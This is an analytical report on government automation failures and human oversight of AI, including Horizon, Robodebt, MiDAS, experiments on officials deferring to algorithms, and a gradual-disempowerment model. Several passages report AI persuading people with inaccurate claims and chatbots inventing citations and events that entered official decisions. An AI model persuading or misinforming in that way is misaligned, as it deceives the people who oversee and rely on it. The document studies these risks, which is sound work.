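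Judges quashed the first convictions in 2020 (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026), but most remained in place. The campaign sped up sharply after ITV broadcast a drama about Bates in January 2024 (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*). Within five months Parliament had passed an act quashing hundreds of convictions at once. Neither the evidence nor the government's powers had changed much since 2019, but far more voters now knew about the case.

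By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of Horizon claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers, who own the Post Office, are paying for most of this redress after also paying for the Post Office's defence.

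The inquiry has not finished its account of who was to blame. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was "some months away" from finishing and would publish the remaining five volumes together. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only the first volume in mid-November. The department's and UK Government Investments' accounts of themselves come from their lawyers' submissions, and Williams may reject those accounts.

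### Robodebt: a formula that lawyers had already rejected

This kind of failure also happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was run by departments that answered directly to ministers rather than by an arm's-length company. From 2016, the scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients reported each fortnight with tax office records of their annual income. When the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

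Suppose, to simplify, that an unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The system averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of those 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,850 that she does not owe.

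Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but can give the wrong one for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits. They had to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful without a change in the law. Cabinet approved the plan in 2015 based on a proposal that left out this advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the proposal, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. Officials later misled the ombudsman as well. Cabinet and the ombudsman both had formal powers they could have used, but they lacked accurate information about whether the scheme was lawful.

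Recipients could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the need for a ruling. It did not concede in court until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

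The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. When an appeals system corrects one claim at a time, as this one did, an agency can keep a bad rule by settling with anyone who challenges it.

### MiDAS: what human involvement changed

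Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar calculation with its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began issuing fraud findings in October 2013. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, MiDAS could average earnings over a whole quarter and treat the average as weekly income. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using, and could treat a failure to respond within ten days as fraud. Claimants then owed the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt before interest.

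The state's own review makes this case unusually informative, because it separated two kinds of decision.

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The total is about 44,000 false accusations. Cases with some human involvement went wrong about half as often, but still far too often for that involvement to count as a safeguard. Staff may have received easier cases, so the review cannot show how much they improved the decisions.

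The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015, after about two years. Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the agency then settled for $20 million.

### A system that Amsterdam stopped

Inquiries into disasters, like histories of captured broadcasters, cannot show how often public bodies lose control, because agencies that stop a bad system early seldom leave much of a record. Amsterdam is an exception because it let reporters examine its work. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, describes Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation.

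City staff tested the model before using it and found that it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. They adjusted the training data, and the bias seemed to go away. In 2023 they tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed it throughout. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

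| | Formal authority | Who knew of the errors | Who could contest | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The board, with ministers as shareholder | Fujitsu engineers and some Post Office staff | Postmasters, in court and mostly alone | About 20 years, from first complaints to judgment |
| Robodebt | Cabinet | Government lawyers, and recipients with payslips | Recipients, one debt at a time | Over three years |
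| MiDAS | A state agency | Claimants and their employers | Claimants who saw the notice in time | About two years to stop, nine to win damages |
| Smart Check | An elected alderman | The city's own analysts and caseworkers | A recipients' council, before full use | Within the trial |

The city had an advantage because the people who found the errors worked for the person who could act on them. It also still had caseworkers whose decisions it could compare with the model's, and it did not yet rely on the model for any savings. But Dutch politicians had reason to be careful, since the national government had resigned in 2021 after tax officials falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. How one city behaved after such a scandal is weak evidence of how others would behave.

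Correction can also be quick when everyone affected learns the outcome at the same time. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a formula that set about 39% of A-level grades below teachers' estimates. Students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with those estimates. The government abandoned the formula four days later.

### What carries over to modern AI

These older systems were mostly easier to check than a modern AI model. Anyone with a calculator and a year's payslips could refute a Robodebt calculation, and an engineer could trace a false Horizon loss to a particular fault. When a neural network scores a benefit claim, there is no faulty line of code for the claimant's lawyer to point to. Australian officials took more than three years to withdraw Robodebt's formula even though it was easy to check, so there is little reason to expect officials to correct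 a less transparent system faster.

The Post Office could tell courts that computers don't invent losses, and people believed it. Few people would now believe the same of a chatbot, which works in the public's favour. But an agency might still make the claim for a scoring model with a good average record, even though that record would give little information about the kinds of claimant the model handles badly.

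The way these institutions shifted the burden of proof doesn't depend on the technology. Each of the three failed systems produced an accusation, officials started by assuming it was true, and the accused had to disprove it with records they had lost or that someone else held. When people paid without protest, that seemed to show that the system worked, as it does when claimants in the benefits case never appeal.

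### Losing the people who could check

The Post Office depended so heavily on Fujitsu that it could not have audited Horizon without it. Fujitsu wrote the code, held the detailed transaction records and limited by contract how often the Post Office could ask for them. Postmasters were still using a version of Horizon when Williams reported in 2025, and the Post Office had named companies to take over from Fujitsu only by November 2026.

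Michigan's unemployment agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced MiDAS. With them it lost expertise in recognizing honest mistakes on claim forms, though not in programming.

Governments now buying AI have a similar shortage. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also found only 33 entries on the public register where departments are supposed to describe their algorithms. A department can buy AI well without being able to build it, as long as it has someone who can test what the supplier delivers.

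Hiring an outside reviewer may not solve the problem, because the reviewer can rely on automated systems too. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. The report, published in 2025, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato, the case that ended Robodebt. The department accepted the report without noticing the errors, which a university researcher, Christopher Rudge, later spotted. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a generative AI model and refunded part of the fee.

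### Generative AI in government: announcements and decisions

Official counts show that government use of AI is growing quickly, but they don't show who makes the decisions. The US Government Accountability Office found in July 2025 that generative AI uses at a group of federal agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Such a count may include both a tool that tidies meeting notes and one that recommends cancelling a contract.

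Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which owns the Post Office, tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with its own staff in late 2024. Users liked it and reported saving time on written work, but the evaluation found no good evidence that the department became more productive. About a fifth of those surveyed said they had noticed made-up information in the assistant's output. The survey could not count the errors that users missed.

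In June 2025, ProPublica reported that a software engineer from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used a language model to label as "munchable" the contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. Officials said that staff reviewed the list before cancelling any contracts. Staff kept formal authority over the decisions, but the model's output determined which contracts had to be defended.

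An AI error can also enter a decision without the decision-makers knowing. In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham's city council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, on police advice. The police dossier mentioned trouble at an earlier match against West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that his force had not used AI, then wrote in January 2026 that the false match had come from the chatbot Copilot. He retired within days. An official inspector found several other errors and exaggerations in the advice, so the ban did not rest on the chatbot's error alone. But the safety group did not know that a chatbot had contributed to the advice, and MPs found out only by asking repeatedly.

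Albania's virtual minister, Diella, is the best-known case of AI in government, but also the one with the least evidence that AI decided anything. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital assistant, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over the awarding of contracts and make them free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

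If Diella starts ranking bids, authority will lie partly with whoever sets its criteria and controls the documents it receives. AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, also buys the government's computer systems. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders.

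## Experiments on officials who receive machine advice and citizens who learn of it

Michigan's review of MiDAS could not show whether human involvement made the agency's fraud findings more accurate. Researchers can answer that kind of question in experiments by randomly choosing who gets a machine's advice. But most of these experiments last only minutes and use invented cases, so they reveal little about an agency that has relied on a system for ten years.

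### Officials who see a prediction

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. An official with this bias may refuse a valid claim because the system recommended refusal, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 but run before ChatGPT existed. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

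This is reassuring only about whether officials defer more to machines than to people. If 70% of officials follow a bad prediction from an algorithm and 70% follow the same prediction from an expert, the experiment shows no automation bias, but most officials have still followed bad advice. For an owner who wants to know who really decides, the 70% matters more than the difference between the groups.

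The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the system treats everyone alike. Suppose a benefits system wrongly recommends refusing ten valid claims from each of two groups. If officials correct five of the mistakes in one group and two in the other, five people in the first group and eight in the second are wrongly denied benefits. An audit of the system's recommendations alone would not reveal this difference.

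The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other people in general, or take more care to hide prejudice in a survey.

Officials in real jobs sometimes disregard a machine's mistaken advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines an American child-abuse hotline where staff saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information independent of the score, since they could hear the caller and look up the family's records. The paper cites earlier research in which people relied more on machines when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when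 they had to answer to others.

Judges may also give a prediction little weight. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail. They reported in 2023 that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. However, a score is a weak adviser because it can't answer questions or draft the ruling.

### Judges who use a language model

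*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. In one group, 1,197 judges got access to JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on a language model, and training in how to use it. Another 180 got access and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

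JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. It cites the passages it retrieves so that judges can check them. Judges who received the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the group without access. For judges who took only the general course, the increases were about 10 logins and 25 prompts.

Courts also resolved more cases, an estimated 1,848 more a year (6.3% of the average) in a district where about 20% of judges had received the tool and specific training. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of individual judges, because the court records exist only by district and cover one year after the training began. Other changes may have helped the districts that had more trained judges.

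There is no sign that judges closed cases faster by deciding them badly. The rate of appeals barely changed, and a language model's comparisons of judges' written opinions suggested that their quality improved slightly. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's comparisons about as often as they agreed with each other.

But these measures could easily miss bad advice that judges had accepted. Suppose the trained judges decide 200 of a district's 1,000 cases, and JudgeGPT leads them to the wrong result in five. If one of the five parties who wrongly lost appeals, the district has one extra appeal, which would be hard to notice in one year of data. To measure deference, researchers would have to plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers and count how many the judges corrected.

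The training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for tasks such as improving a text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer takes longer to detect. This resembles the remedy of delegating a narrow class of tasks, although the judges were following advice and could still ask JudgeGPT anything.

Mehmood and colleagues also wrote hidden instructions for JudgeGPT that judges could not edit. The Federal Judicial Academy, a public body, deployed the tool, and a private company supplied the model. A judge who relied on JudgeGPT therefore also relied on the researchers, the academy and the company, whatever formal authority she kept.

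An AI adviser may also weigh a case differently from the judge it advises. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which did influence the judges. People will disagree about which approach is better. The judges did not see the model's opinion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it.

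US federal judges say they seldom take such advice. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reported a 2026 survey in which 1.8% of them said they used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% to "inform decisions". The judges said other court staff used AI more than they did, and they may not know about all of that use. A judge who reads a clerk's memo could be receiving a chatbot's advice without knowing it, as Birmingham's safety group did when it read the police dossier.

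### Does a human reviewer restore control?

Many governments promise that a person will review what an algorithm recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the review these policies expect, and that promising it makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

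Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show evidence that its reviewers can do the job, and then to submit the plan for public approval. The hotline case suggests that he may be too pessimistic about reviewers who have their own information. But it also supports his proposal, because nobody would have known how well the hotline staff performed if no one had checked.

Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers, including having the system explain its answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Explanations worked better in maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) when they made an answer much easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers when checking took less effort than solving the maze themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's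 terms, a useful explanation reduces the effort the owner needs to become informed, while a merely persuasive one raises her opinion of the adviser.

Another remedy makes people think before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the recommendation, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. But people rated the designs that helped most the worst, so an agency that chose software based on staff ratings would probably reject them.

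*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested the effect of putting an extra step between users and a language model's answer on some topics. Users consulted the model less, with little effect on their accuracy, but they also changed their behaviour on topics without the extra step. An agency that slowed staff down on refusals might therefore also change how they handle approvals.

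Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people received an AI's recommendation, sometimes with a second opinion. When people always saw a second opinion, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When they could choose whether to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes avoided the extra rejections of correct recommendations.

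Whether second opinions reduce errors overall depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 claims, and second opinions lead officials to accept five of its ten mistakes instead of eight, but also to reject ten of its correct recommendations instead of five. That prevents three errors and adds five, so the agency makes two more errors overall, even though its officials overrule the system more often and may look more in control.

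Reviewers also need time. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes, assessed exam answers from three AI models. They found serious legal errors and warned that one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but an official with two minutes per file has to decide whether to look for them at all, whereas the Polish judges knew that finding faults was their task.

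### Advisers who can persuade

A reviewer can also read carefully and still accept a bad argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this danger in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

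The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI.

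Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still won by 4.1 points. It lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

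Persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, even when the claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Telling officials to watch for falsehoods may therefore not be enough to protect them. A board could require AI advisers to submit short papers and give members time to check them, but short papers would also leave out some accurate information.

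The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. The money was real, but a minister deciding on a large contract has far more reason to be careful than someone giving away a few pence.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters more for elections, where voters may change their minds back in the months before they vote, than for boards, where directors vote at the end of the meeting.

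The participants were volunteers in online surveys, and officials who know a subject well might be harder to persuade. The AI's persuasive advantage over people was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, so knowledge seems to protect only modestly against it. But officials usually know something about their advisers' interests and past mistakes, which the participants did not.

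Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions their models can be used to argue for. A government that owned the supplier would have the same power and might use it more openly than a company would, but the experiments did not compare the two.

### What citizens feel when they learn of it

While the experiments on officials concern the bottom of the chain of delegation, Wuttke and colleagues studied the citizens at the top. In a preregistered survey, they asked British residents how much control they felt they had after reading about AI in government. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions.

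For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. One described people doing the work, and another described an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three each added a problem of dependency, contestability or assessability to the favourable account of AI.

| What people read | Sense of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | about 4.50 |
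| Benefits, but hard to contest | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but hard to assess | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but dependency | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same scale, even though it also made them feel they had less control over it. In the three versions that described problems, trust fell below its level under human officials.

The share of people who scored above the midpoint for loss of control rose from 45.4% in the human condition to 81.6% in the dependency condition. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share in the human condition who wanted more AI in government, which may be a coincidence or an error. The average scores don't depend on that figure and also show a large increase.

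Only 23% of people who read about the benefits wanted still more AI. Wuttke and colleagues think this is because the system described in the text had already met most of the demand for AI. Some readers may instead have been put off, since their sense of lost control rose. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a problem wanted less AI.

The survey measured perceived control by asking people who had read hypothetical texts whether they agreed with general statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Their answers show how a description makes people feel, but an agency could change the description without changing who makes the decisions, or lose its last experienced caseworker without any citizen noticing.

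The wording of the texts probably explains part of the effect. The tax version on dependency described layoffs, errors that nobody could trace and an authority "at the mercy of the AI system". The version on contestability ended with "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The human version mentioned delays and occasional mistakes, but nothing as alarming. A fairer comparison would include human officials who were just as impossible to challenge, or a tax office just as dependent on a private contractor. Without those versions, the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of a badly run state.

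Wuttke and colleagues see their results as a warning of "failure by success". But the survey measures only how people react when they read about the early benefits and the later problems in one sitting. People who had received good service for years might be more forgiving, or angrier because they had relied on it.

### An experiment that would test ownership

None of these experiments varied who owned the AI system. The closest is Wuttke and colleagues' text on assessability, in which the manufacturer refuses to disclose how it trained the AI. The text includes several other complaints, so nobody can isolate the effect of that detail. In Pakistan, every judge with access used the same tool from the same public academy.

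In a simple experiment, researchers would give benefits officials identical advice and tell each official, at random, that it came from a model owned by a public agency, a private supplier or a cooperative. They would plant errors in some of the recommendations and measure the share that officials corrected. If officials trusted a public model more, they might check it less, and public ownership would then weaken human control at the point where officials review the model's advice.

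Such a test would need about 1,470 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 60% to 65%. With ten errors per official, that is about 150 officials in each group, or perhaps twice as many if some officials are much more careful than others.

The rights that come with ownership matter more than the label, so a better experiment would also vary whether officials could inspect the system's records and have its threshold changed. If these rights improved corrections equally under every label, a government could get the same benefit by writing the rights into a contract with a private supplier.

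Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should study the organisational and institutional problems that can follow from individual biases. That would take a field experiment lasting years. A government could give 60 local benefits offices the same open model, such as Apertus, and randomly assign whether a public body or a company runs it for each office. Researchers would record how often staff overruled the model, how often the operator agreed to changes an office requested, and how long known faults lasted. Once a year, each office would process a day's claims without the model to test whether its staff still could.

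A second check would have to catch the planted errors before any decision went out, so that no claimant lost money because of the experiment. That check would make the offices safer than ordinary ones. The experiment also could not randomise the upper links of the chain, because all 60 offices would answer to the same minister and voters.

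## Whether public ownership removes the pressure to automate decisions

A public agency has no investors to pay and usually no competitor, so it could keep people involved in its decisions even where software would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect private companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more control to AI. If competition for profit is the reason people are removed from decisions, public ownership should allow them to stay involved.

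Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* argues that nationalising AI would not remove the pressure to automate, because employers would still want AI to make workers' knowledge cheaper. The argument is strong against a public stake in a supplier, since an insurer that buys software from a half-public OpenAI still has the same wage bill. It is weaker where the public body is itself the employer, because whether that body needs to save on wages depends on what happens when it overspends.

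### When somebody else covers the losses

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied socialist economies, where the state kept loss-making firms in business. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) called a budget constraint soft when an organisation can spend more than it earns because another institution, typically the state, will pay the difference. The state may do this through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The constraint is softer when managers think a rescue is more likely. Kornai thought this caused waste, because managers who expect a rescue take less notice of prices.

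The same waste could protect caseworkers. Suppose software would save a benefits agency £6 million a year, and the head of the agency thinks that human decisions are worth £2 million a year to claimants. If the agency has to cover the £6 million itself, she will buy the software. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the finance ministry will cover the overspend, keeping her staff costs the agency only £600,000 on average, so she keeps them. She would do the same whenever she thought the chance of a rescue was above two-thirds, although taxpayers would still pay the full £6 million.

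A soft budget would equally protect an agency head who kept a large staff because she liked running a large one. It could also pay for an expensive AI system that nobody needed.

State companies' protection from failure doesn't usually come from a decision to keep people employed, either. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare it with other commitment problems in economics. A finance ministry may sincerely promise not to rescue anyone and then find a rescue less painful than a collapse, just as a government may be unable to keep its promise about inflation. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, adds that officials who supervise a failing state company prefer to keep it going and gamble on a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting the loss. The protection could therefore end as soon as a new minister arrives who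 can blame the loss on her predecessor.

Some evidence suggests that soft budgets protected jobs. Bertero and Rondi (1997), in *Does debt discipline state-owned firms?*, studied 1,318 state-owned and private Italian manufacturers between 1977 and 1993. In the late 1980s, European economic policy pushed the Italian government to cover its companies' losses less readily. Under the harder budgets, state firms responded to the pressure of debt by raising productivity and cutting jobs. The study covered only manufacturing, and other things changed in Italy at the same time. But the state owned the firms before and after the change, so its willingness to cover losses seems to have mattered more than its ownership.

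Many reformers want public owners to be less willing to support their companies financially. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government with a stake in an AI company should not promise to rescue it automatically or use public contracts to keep it in business if it is unviable. This would protect taxpayers, but it would also remove the financial slack that might have let a publicly owned company keep more people than it needed.

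### Savings targets, backlogs and comparisons

Most government agencies already have fairly strict spending limits, set by the legislature. In March 2025 the British government set a target of cutting departments' administration costs by 15% by the end of the decade, to save more than £2 billion a year. That month, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told civil servants that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Neither measure was a response to demands from investors. Australia's ministers also approved Robodebt partly for its projected savings.

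The British target applies to back offices, but a similar cut to front-line staff would soon force a choice. If an agency that needs 200 caseworkers to decide 5,000 claims a week lost 15% of them, the remaining 170 could decide only 4,250, and 39,000 claims would pile up within a year. To keep up, each caseworker would have to decide more than 29 claims a week instead of 25, or software would have to decide the other 750. The cut could therefore lead the agency to automate decisions without the minister ordering it.

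Backlogs can create the same pressure without a budget cut. Britain's Home Office has no competitor in deciding asylum claims, but it tested AI tools for this work while tens of thousands of people were waiting for an answer. It reported in 2025 that a tool for summarising interviews saved 23 minutes per case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and it removed them from the trial. Officials still made the decisions. A minister who automates to clear a backlog may have the public's interests in mind, because waiting two years for a careful human decision also harms claimants.

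Public bodies are also compared with private ones, even when their users cannot go elsewhere. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis lists the government's lag behind leading private industries as a remaining challenge and advises public managers to encourage their staff to use AI. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with unsupportive ones. Encouragement may explain that gap, or people who like AI may be more likely to call their managers supportive.

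Much of the pressure comes from staff. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union. In the EU, 65% of respondents used AI, but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted it. So at least 46% of EU respondents, or seven in ten of the users, were using AI without knowing of any formal adoption.

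Across all the regions, 79% of users said AI had made them more productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but believing that AI helps is enough to explain why they use it. An official with 60 files on her desk has reason to let a chatbot summarise them, whoever owns the agency. If officials do this, a legislature that promised to keep people in decisions could keep every post and still lose some of the human judgement it pays for.

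### A state-owned bank and a Swedish town

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had a very soft budget. The British government put £45.5 billion into it during the financial crisis and still owned 73% of it in March 2016. That month, the bank announced that it would cut 220 of its face-to-face investment advisers and give customers with less than £250,000 to invest automated online advice instead.

RBS said customers increasingly wanted digital services. It had also lost about £2 billion the year before and was competing with other banks, so it had a strong reason to save money. The government held its RBS shares through a company whose job was to manage them commercially and eventually sell them. An owner that wants to sell a bank at a good price has much the same interest in a smaller wage bill as a private investor.

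Trelleborg, a town in southern Sweden, had no competitors and nothing to sell, but in 2017 it began letting software decide some repeat applications for social assistance. The software followed fixed rules, so it was much simpler than a modern AI model. The town wanted faster decisions and more time for caseworkers to help people find jobs instead of processing forms. It said the number of caseworkers handling applications fell from 11 to three.

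RBS and Trelleborg had different reasons, but both ended up with fewer people giving advice or making decisions. A private bank might have made the same cuts as RBS, perhaps sooner. Trelleborg's reasons were more public-spirited, but its residents had less choice. RBS customers who disliked automated advice could take their savings to another bank, while people applying for social assistance in Trelleborg could not apply in another town without moving there.

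When another Swedish municipality, Kungsbacka, tried to copy Trelleborg, 12 of its 16 caseworkers resigned. The resignations illustrate an attraction of AI that Kulveit and colleagues mention: unlike officials, AI systems that stay under control do not build up power of their own, take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A private employer may also want obedient staff, but a government has more to gain from them because its staff include police officers and soldiers.

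### Do public bodies automate less than private ones?

Gallup's polling for the last quarter of 2025 found little difference between American employees in the two sectors.

| Use of AI at work | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Any use, at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Frequent use, at least several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Occasional use | 22% | 16% |
| Employer has a clear AI strategy, according to the employee | 37% | 53% |

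These are raw percentages, and Makridis notes that the private sector has a smaller share of white-collar jobs, so similar totals could hide a large difference between comparable jobs. Suppose 70% of public employees and 50% of private ones work at desks, and 15% of the other employees in each sector use AI. To produce the totals in the table, about 55% of public desk workers and 67% of private ones would have to use it. The shares of desk workers are invented, but the example shows why similar totals are weak evidence that ownership makes no difference.

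Some evidence from China suggests that a public owner can be a source of the pressure to automate. *Chinese AI* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, describes state-owned companies as the leading adopters of large language models because of their strong finances and government support. According to Table.Media's *State-owned companies lead adoption of AI* (2025), Chinese state-owned companies started 931 projects to buy AI in 2024, and the 551 with published prices were worth 3.22 billion yuan, about half the market. The state body that supervises these companies was urging them to adopt AI.

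Yet *The role of artificial intelligence in corporate digital strategies* found that after Chinese firms introduced AI, digital transformation progressed less in state-owned firms than in private ones. Both findings could be true if state-owned firms buy AI because officials want them to, then change little about how they work. State-owned firms also operate in different industries from private ones. Neither source measured how many decisions people still made.

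None of these comparisons follows an organisation through a change of owner while its tasks and budget stay the same, so nobody has isolated the effect of public ownership on automation. Bertero and Rondi's study comes closest, but it covers the reverse case, in which the budget changed and the owner stayed the same. It suggests that researchers should compare how strict the budget limits are before they attribute results to ownership.

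### Delegation that deepens as skill shrinks

An agency that automates under pressure might find it harder to stop later. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, turns this idea into a model. In it, institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and bypass it. Their people then lose the ability to question the AI, which makes further delegation look sensible. Sahoo writes the change in human capacity *C* from one year to the next as

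*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*U*ₜ)

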